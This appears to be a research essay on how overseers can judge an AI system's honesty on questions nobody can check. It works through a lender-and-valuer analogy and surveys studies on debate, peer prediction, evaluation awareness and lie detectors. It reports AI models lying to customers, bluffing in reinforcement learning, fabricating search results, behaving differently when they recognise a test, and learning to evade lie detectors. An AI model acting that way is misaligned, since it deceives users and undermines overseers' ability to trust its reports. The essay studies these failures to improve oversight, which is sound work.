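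This protects the judge from false arguments but also defeats some true ones. The estimator can defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its parts, unless the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities assigned to the parts don't change it much. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also allows the estimator's work to grow quickly with the number of parts, by a factor of about a thousand when the prover divides a claim into six parts instead of three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability.

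Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a guarantee for each individual question with a simpler method. Suppose a debater claims that most papers on a subject support some conclusion, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If most papers don't support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed. A challenger who picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one, and sixteen picks will find one about 99% of the time. The challenger needs to understand the structure of the argument, but doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

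If each paper's reliability rests on a similar argument, and so on for three levels, the chance in one debate falls but is still at least 1 in 64. About 290 debates are then enough for 99% confidence. With 99 claims at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

If the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single mistake would overturn it, and the challenger would have to check all 50. Under the rules, a debater who relies on an argument this fragile loses, even if the argument is correct. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A debater could successfully defend a valuation based on many comparable sales, but not a claim that the seller owns the house, because ownership depends on every past transfer having been valid. The proof also assumes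 that the judge answers the final question correctly, so debate can't help when no part of a claim can be checked.

Experiments give debate some support. In studies reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were more accurate with two opposed models than with one model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive results come from experiments that denied the judge reference material, which creates an artificial need for help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, though the success rate fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

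### Asking several sources

Comparing two valuers reveals only the difference between their biases, but that can still help against selective misreporting. Suppose each valuer has a 25% chance of being selective, independently of the other, and selective valuers add 2 to every unsold house. There is a 38% chance that exactly one of them is selective, and then their figures for unsold houses will differ by about 2. The lender won't know which one is lying, but it will know that a secret survey is worth paying for. If the two agree, there is a 10% chance that both are selective. If three valuers agree, the chance that all three are selective is about 4%.

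Those figures assume that the valuers are independent. If one broker has bribed either every valuer in town or none of them, the valuers will always agree, and the lender's doubt will stay at 25% however many it asks. A second source therefore helps most when it has a different employer, different data and different reasons to lie.

### Paying sources to predict one another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) sets out peer prediction, which pays a source according to how well its report helps to predict another source's report. The method doesn't require checking whether the reports are true. Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a related method, in which people also predict how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

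Suppose two valuers each judge whether a house is worth more than $300,000. Both answers are equally likely to be right, and each valuer independently forms the right view 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time. The lender can score a report by the logarithm of how much it raises the probability of the other valuer's answer:

- agreement scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31
- disagreement scores ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45

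If the other valuer is honest, a valuer gains 0.07 points on average by reporting honestly and loses 0.21 by reversing the report. To outweigh a $500 bribe, the lender must therefore pay more than about $1,840 per point. At that rate, a valuer earns about $570 for agreeing with the other and loses about $820 for disagreeing, and an honest valuer makes about $120 per house on average. The incentive works just as well for houses that will never sell.

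Valuers can defeat this remedy by colluding. If both say "more than $300,000" every time, they always agree and each collects $570 each time. A lender that notices this can change its predictions so that such answers earn nothing. But if two valuers add the same amount to every exact figure, their reports still predict each other as well as honest reports do. If the lender learns what to expect from those reports, it will pay the two as much as it would pay honest valuers, and they can also keep the bribes.

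In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models. They prove that if all participants share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, a weaker version of the result holds for large and varied groups. The theorems don't cover collusion.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well on peer prediction, using a model with only 135 million parameters to make the predictions. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. In other tests, language-model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times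 their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

These results are encouraging for a method that doesn't use the right answers. However, the deceptive participants were instructed to deceive on every question, and all the questions had known answers, which Qiu and colleagues used to measure accuracy. The experiments therefore didn't include a source that was honest on checkable questions and deceptive on the rest.

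Where some claims can be checked, simple audits may work better than peer prediction. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied students who grade one another's work. They compared many forms of peer prediction with a simple rule that sometimes rewards a student for agreeing with a teaching assistant's grade and otherwise rewards the student unconditionally. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019) reports that this rule gives stronger incentives with fewer checks. Their model assumes that each student chooses only between high and low effort, whereas a valuer chooses how much to inflate. The rule also needs an assistant who can grade any piece of work. Peer prediction still offers an incentive when nobody can check a claim, but no audit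 can then expose a group that colludes.

### What each remedy changes

Concealing which claims will be checked raises ρ, because a source that can't tell checked claims from unchecked ones has to treat them alike. Comparing sold houses with similar unsold ones also raises ρ. These remedies suit a lender that already has plenty of sale prices, since a higher ρ makes each price more informative about the unsold houses.

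Delayed checks, debate and tests of what a claim implies let the lender check more of what a valuer reports. Using several independent valuers partly does the same, by showing where their biases differ. A lender gains more from these remedies than from better secrecy if it has few sale prices, or if its unsold houses are unlike any that sell.

Audits and peer prediction change the valuer's incentives, and delayed checks do too if the valuer cares about the outcome. These remedies can produce honest figures without revealing whether the valuer is honest, so a long run of accurate figures is not a reason to end them.

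## What this means for overseeing AI systems

An overseer of an AI system is in the lender's position. Developers train a language model partly by rewarding answers that people or programs can check, and they test it on questions with known answers, which correspond to the houses that sell. People then rely on the model for work that nobody checks, which corresponds to the houses that never sell. Such work includes summarising more evidence than anyone has time to read, or judging whether a large program is safe to run.

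Unlike the lender, the overseer can change how the source learns and examine the computation that produces each answer. Both help, but the overseer still has to know how far results from checkable questions carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked.

### Whether honesty carries over

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether an AI system trained to answer honestly where people can check its answers will also answer honestly where they can't. The experiment uses a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Trainers who don't speak French can use a grammar book and a dictionary to teach it to answer questions about grammar and the meanings of words. They can't check its answers about a French writer's tone, although the model must have learned something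 about tone because it uses tone to predict the next word.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives accurate answers | trained | trained | unknown |

The experiment can fill in the last cell because bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone after training. Some subjects are harder than others, so Christiano suggested comparing a model trained on a subject with a model that wasn't trained on it.

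He guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not be enough, but that also rewarding plausible answers about tone would help. Even a trainer who speaks no French can reject an answer that doesn't address the question. Rejecting such answers leaves models that either tell the truth or bluff convincingly, and a model that already tells the truth about grammar and definitions might learn to do the same about tone more easily than to bluff. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. One reason for doubt is that a model that always sounds plausible but is right about tone only half the time would fit the training as well as an honest one.

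Christiano was most interested in experiments with three to five categories, because an overseer has only a few. There are questions that people can answer quickly, questions that need careful thought, questions that only a very thorough analysis gets right, and questions that people never get right. The calculation for the lender's districts also shows what a few categories can achieve. If the biases in any two categories have a correlation of ρ, unlimited checks in k categories leave the bias in a new one with a variance of

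s² × [ 1 − kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ]

With s² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for one category, 0.63 for three, 0.58 for five and 0.50 for an unlimited number. One category therefore provides half the reduction that an unlimited number would, and three provide three-quarters. The formula assumes that the new category is as closely related to the others as they are to one another, which is doubtful for questions that people never get right.

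### Telling people what they want to hear

Christiano's main worry was what he called the instrumental policy, in which a system learns to tell people what they want to hear. When people can check an answer, they want to hear the truth, so a system following this policy gives the same answers as an honest one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is for the selective misreporter, and testing can't separate the two systems. Training can't separate them either, because it rewards both equally.

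When graders make mistakes, they can reward a model more for saying what they believe than for telling the truth. Suppose graders judge answers to 1,000 questions and are wrong about 50 of them. An honest model earns 950 rewards, while a model that always says what the graders believe earns 1,000. If the developers find and remove those 50 questions, the two models tie at 950.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a similar failure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault using the system's knowledge. The reporter might learn to translate that knowledge into English. It might instead become a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the camera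 would believe. If thieves take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports a theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe. The two agree in every training example where the person watching was right.

A human simulator is a selective misreporter that doesn't need a motive or a list of what the overseer can check. It gives the answer people would give, even when they would be wrong. Developers will expose it if they ask questions that most people get wrong but that an expensive investigation can answer, much as the lender's secret surveys expose a dishonest valuer. But if they then train the model on those questions, it may learn to simulate a more careful person.

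Christiano expected simple forms of the instrumental policy to appear well before deliberate deception, because a system can learn to please people without planning long-term or understanding its training. So an overseer who finds no sign that a system intends to deceive hasn't ruled out selective misreporting.

### When checkable rewards teach a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how such a habit develops during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the answers that earn more reward more likely. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program works. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a computer can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no set of tests can confirm, because a program can pass them all and still have a bug. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct"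 whenever the tests find nothing wrong, then when the tests have missed a bug, it always earns the reward by answering "correct", but earns it by looking for the bug only if it finds one.

The model's choice depends mainly on a payoff ratio. This is the reward for a confirmed bug times the model's success rate when it reports one, divided by the reward for answering "correct". One model in the study succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts. If both answers earn 1, its ratio is 0.735, and bluffing with "correct" earns more than an honest attempt. If "correct" still earns 1, the reward for a confirmed bug has to exceed 1.36 before honest attempts earn more.

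Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on logic puzzles, on programs and on school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest kind of answer in at most 20% of the cases where it could bluff. In seven sets of conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Runs with a ratio well below 1 usually collapsed, and some of those models gave honest answers in 3% of cases or fewer.

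When the ratio was just below 1, the result depended on how fast the model improved. In four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because the model's attempts succeeded more often with practice. Honesty collapsed in all four comparison runs, where Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so the model could not earn more reward by improving.

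Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, compared with 80% and 74% before this training. Developers can do better by starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. Three runs that used this approach on harder puzzles never fell below 67% honesty, while three runs that used the lower reward from the start ended between 20% and 47%.

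A collapsed model moves towards the answer nobody can confirm, like the suspects who leave checkable details out of their statements. Suppose it reports bugs in three of a hundred buggy programs and calls the rest correct. An overseer that checks the three reports may find them all accurate and learn nothing about the other 97 programs.

The researchers deliberately rewarded bluffs, so the study doesn't show how often developers do so by accident. On the logic puzzles, where either answer can have a proof, the models stayed at least 90% honest when the researchers rewarded only answers with a valid proof. Developers should do the same wherever a model can prove every possible answer, but they can't where only one answer can have a proof, as with "buggy" and "correct".

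### Lying to customers who might check

Another experiment kept the claims checkable and varied how likely the other side was to check them. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), eighteen models played customer-service agents whose employer would save money by denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund to their card. In the test, called KnownLieBench, each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and a later denial counted as a lie only if that answer was correct. The main version gave the models a reason to lie but didn't instruct them to.

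Simulated customers could look up the company's policy in every conversation, but those that began with more trust in the agent were less likely to do so. The models lied in about 24% to 25% of conversations at every level of trust, though the rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. Among the eleven models that lied often enough to compare, distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting customers caught 32%.

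An overseer that had tested these models only with distrustful customers would have predicted their average lying rate with trusting customers quite well. This is some evidence that results carry over, but the agents had to infer each customer's trust from the conversation, and the customer could look up every entitlement the agents lied about. In MixTalk, where the sender knew which claims the receiver could check, three of the five models misstated the uncheckable claims more. Models may need to know what the receiver can check before it affects what they say.

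Counting lies also missed a change in how well the models lied. After the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples chosen for successful deception, the models lied about as often under the incentive as they had before, but their lies succeeded more often in conversations without it.

### False answers on particular subjects

A model can also be dishonest about a few topics and reliable on others. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject or say something false.

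The researchers generated 960 questions on twelve such subjects and kept the hundred that one of the models answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and ninety for the final test. They asked each question ten times and compared the answers with facts taken from an uncensored model. Answers from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, contained 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers contained 73%. The model must already have had these facts, because the examples contained nothing about the censored subjects.

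An overseer who tested this model on chemistry and geography would have learned little about its answers on Tiananmen Square. The study doesn't measure the size of the difference between subjects, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the models answered badly, and their main results don't include ordinary subjects. The falsehoods also differ from those of a selective misreporter, which lies where it is unlikely to be checked. These depend on the subject, and anyone with an uncensored encyclopedia can check them. Still, they show that training can give a model a narrow bias that tests on other subjects would miss.

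Casademunt and colleagues mention one incident that is closer to selective misreporting. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results, knowing that the user could not verify it. One incident doesn't show how often this happens.

Their results also suggest that if an overseer asks a long series of factual questions in one conversation, the model may become more honest than it is in ordinary use. Putting sixteen earlier questions and answers before a sensitive question made the models considerably more truthful. Most of this effect may come from filling the conversation with other material, because unrelated chat also made the models more truthful.

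### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

Suppose a model misreports 10% of the time in ordinary use and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the overseer will measure a misreporting rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate will be 7.9%, which is still a useful warning. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be only 1%. Researchers usually identify test recognition from mentions of it in the model's reasoning, so they may underestimate how often it happens.

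Recognising a test is different from recognising a checkable question. A model that is honest only in tests may lie about checkable matters in ordinary use, so an overseer can catch it by checking a random sample of its ordinary answers afterwards. A model that misreports only what it thinks nobody can check would pass that check too, unless the overseer can establish some of those facts.

### Detecting lies without checking the facts

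A lie detector would give the overseer evidence about an answer that nobody can check. Researchers in this field usually define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. The simplest detector asks the model whether it lied. Another gives the model's written reasoning to a second model, which acts as a judge. A third is a classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it produces an answer. (The literature calls this classifier a probe, which here means a question.)

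*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on versions of Claude that lied in five different situations. In one, the researchers had trained the model to follow instructions written in a cipher and to deny knowing about them, so an overseer who couldn't read the cipher couldn't tell whether the denial was true. The researchers did not let any method learn from labelled examples of the lies it would be tested on. They reasoned that honesty matters most where people can't check it, and that an overseer would have no such examples there.

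Training the models on unrelated examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The results for lie detection are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Asking the model to judge its own statements gave 0.82, and asking a version with the honesty training gave 0.88.

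A detector with a score of 0.88 can still miss most lies. If its outputs for lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it will catch only about 25% of lies.

Lies seem to be easier to detect in larger models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models that they had prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a detector during training to send suspicious answers to a more reliable grader. Undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion.

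Those rates also suggest that training favoured the lies that the detector missed. The researchers had set the detector to catch 99% of the deceptive answers in the data they used for training. If it had worked as well on the models' answers after training, no more than 1% of responses could have been undetected lies.

### Lies unlike those in the detector's training

Cooney and colleagues also trained thirteen models to keep a secret. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models with a deliberately planted fault. Cooney and colleagues checked that each model's reasoning contained the hidden belief, because a model that repeats a denial from its training may not be lying. When they examined seven families of older model organisms,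 they found little evidence that those models held the beliefs their makers supposed.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 answers from open models in twelve situations that encouraged lying, then trained detectors on half the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

The table compares results on lies that resembled those used to develop the detector with results on other lies. For Cooney and colleagues, it compares lies that a prompt had asked for with lies that came from training, and averages the detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. For Hollinsworth and colleagues, it compares detectors trained on data from the same task with detectors trained on other data.

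| Detector | Measure | Similar lies | Other lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues, fine-tuned model | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Cooney and colleagues, activations during the answer | Average accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Cooney and colleagues, activations when asked "did you lie?" | Average accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Cooney and colleagues, answers to unrelated questions | Average accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 |
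| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Llama | Honest answers wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 3.7–14% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen | Honest answers wrongly flagged | 1.9% | 43–67% |

Under the same assumptions as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of all lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. At 0.70 to 0.75, it catches only 6% to 9% of lies. In the last two rows, the detectors still caught 90% of lies, but an expert would have to review between 430 and 670 of every thousand honest answers from the Qwen model, instead of 19.

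Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned to recognize particular situations rather than lying in general. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't do one task also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model again pretended to be less able than it was, but a detector trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The labels are also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when another model reviewed them with full information, and some of the supposed lies may have been confusion.

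The fourth detector that Cooney and colleagues tested, a judge that read the model's reasoning, still had an average accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this judge.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored model could judge its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model if the researchers presented the answers as another model's work. They also trained an activation classifier on unrelated statements, showing the model each one twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The classifier also worked on the censored subjects, although for one of the two models it did worse than asking the model. The falsehoods on these subjects came from a developer's ordinary training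 rather than an experiment on lying, so they may be closer to what an overseer would encounter.

### Training a model to report on itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to improve on asking a model about its own behaviour. The researchers gave a model a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the main assistant did or will do. They rewarded the observer only for accuracy, measured by comparing its answers with the assistant's actual behaviour. The assistant's training also rewards pleasing users, and separating the roles keeps that pressure off the observer.

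The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, including flattery, cheating on programming tasks and false claims to have run code. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.864 for training in general honesty, 0.828 for an outside model that read the conversation and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models with the same training data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant, which seems to give it information that an outside model lacks.

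This is better evidence of transfer than a test on familiar lies, but it comes from one model, and the cheating test had only forty cases. The researchers did not try the observer on models with hidden objectives, where Cooney and colleagues' detectors did worst. They also warn that a fault in the assistant could spread to the observer, and advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

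### The transfer question one level up

Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on lies they already know about. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model organism is lying requires showing what it really believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. A lie that leaves no trace in any setting will never appear in them, however common it is in use.

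An overseer that relies on a detector must therefore ask whether the detector's accuracy on known lies extends to unknown ones, rather than whether the model's honesty on checkable claims extends to the rest. This can still be progress, because the two kinds of transfer may fail for different reasons. A model that can identify which facts the overseer can check may not be able to identify which of its lies the detector would miss. It can learn to do so if its training rewards answers that get past the detector.

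Bottman and Oblomkov found that a detector can fail even when the information it needs is still in the model's activations. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a classifier to the activations of the model that solved logic puzzles. In the runs that later collapsed, the classifier still gave the right one of two puzzles the higher score 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the truth that they no longer reported. But all the scores for one kind of puzzle had shifted, so the classifier, with its original cutoff, matched the model's false answer on 55% to 98% of those puzzles. An overseer could correct the cutoff with a few puzzles whose answers it knew, but it couldn't do this for a subject where it had no answers it could check.

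### What an overseer can claim after a clean set of probes

Suppose an overseer randomly samples 300 checkable questions from a model's ordinary use and finds that the model answered all of them truthfully. If the model misreported 1% of such questions, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The overseer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the model misreports less than 1% of questions of that kind. With the same confidence, the overseer can also rule out a model that misreports every kind of question at the same rate, if that rate is above 1%.

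The claim covers only the kinds of question in the sample, the conditions in which people asked them and the version of the model that answered. The overseer can't claim that the model is honest, or that its answers to uncheckable questions are 99% reliable. Further training can change a model's honesty within a few dozen steps, as it did for Bottman and Oblomkov, so the overseer needs a new sample after each round of training.

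To say anything about uncheckable questions, the overseer has to give a value for ρ and justify it. Unlike the lender, it can treat a checkable subject as uncheckable, train a copy of the model without rewards for accuracy on that subject, and then grade the copy's answers. Repeating this with each checkable subject would show how far honesty carries over under that method of training. This is Christiano's experiment used as a routine test. With only four or five subjects the estimate would be rough, and it wouldn't show whether questions that people never get right are a special case.

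The remaining doubt limits how much the overseer should risk on an answer. In the earlier example with three types of source, after the source had passed ten checks, the receiver still thought there was a 25% chance that its answer to an uncheckable question would be false. With that much doubt, acting on the answer is worthwhile on average only if the harm from acting on a false answer would be less than three times the benefit from acting on a true one.

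A detector can raise that limit. On the secrets planted by Cooney and colleagues, the best detector without access to the reasoning had an average accuracy of 0.65. If such a detector is equally accurate on lies and on honest answers, a verdict of "honest" lowers the chance of a false answer from 25% to 15%, and the overseer can accept a loss of up to 5.6 times the gain. If it has the same average accuracy but almost never flags an honest answer, it misses more lies, so the chance falls only to 19% and the limit is 4.3 times the gain. Asking the same detector for more verdicts may add little, because it will probably miss the same lie again.

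Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. The current evidence supports the weak hope. Their example of the strong hope is a claim made with at least 95% confidence. If the chance of a lie starts at 25%, a detector would have to be right about 86% of the time on that specific kind of lie to support such a claim.

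Some decisions need far more than 95% confidence. If a false answer could do a thousand times as much harm as a true one would do good, the chance of a false answer has to be below 0.1%. Neither clean probes nor current detectors can establish that for a claim nobody can check. The overseer then has to change the decision instead of looking for more reassurance about the model. It can act in small, reversible steps, wait until events allow a check, or accept only answers it can break into checkable parts through debate.
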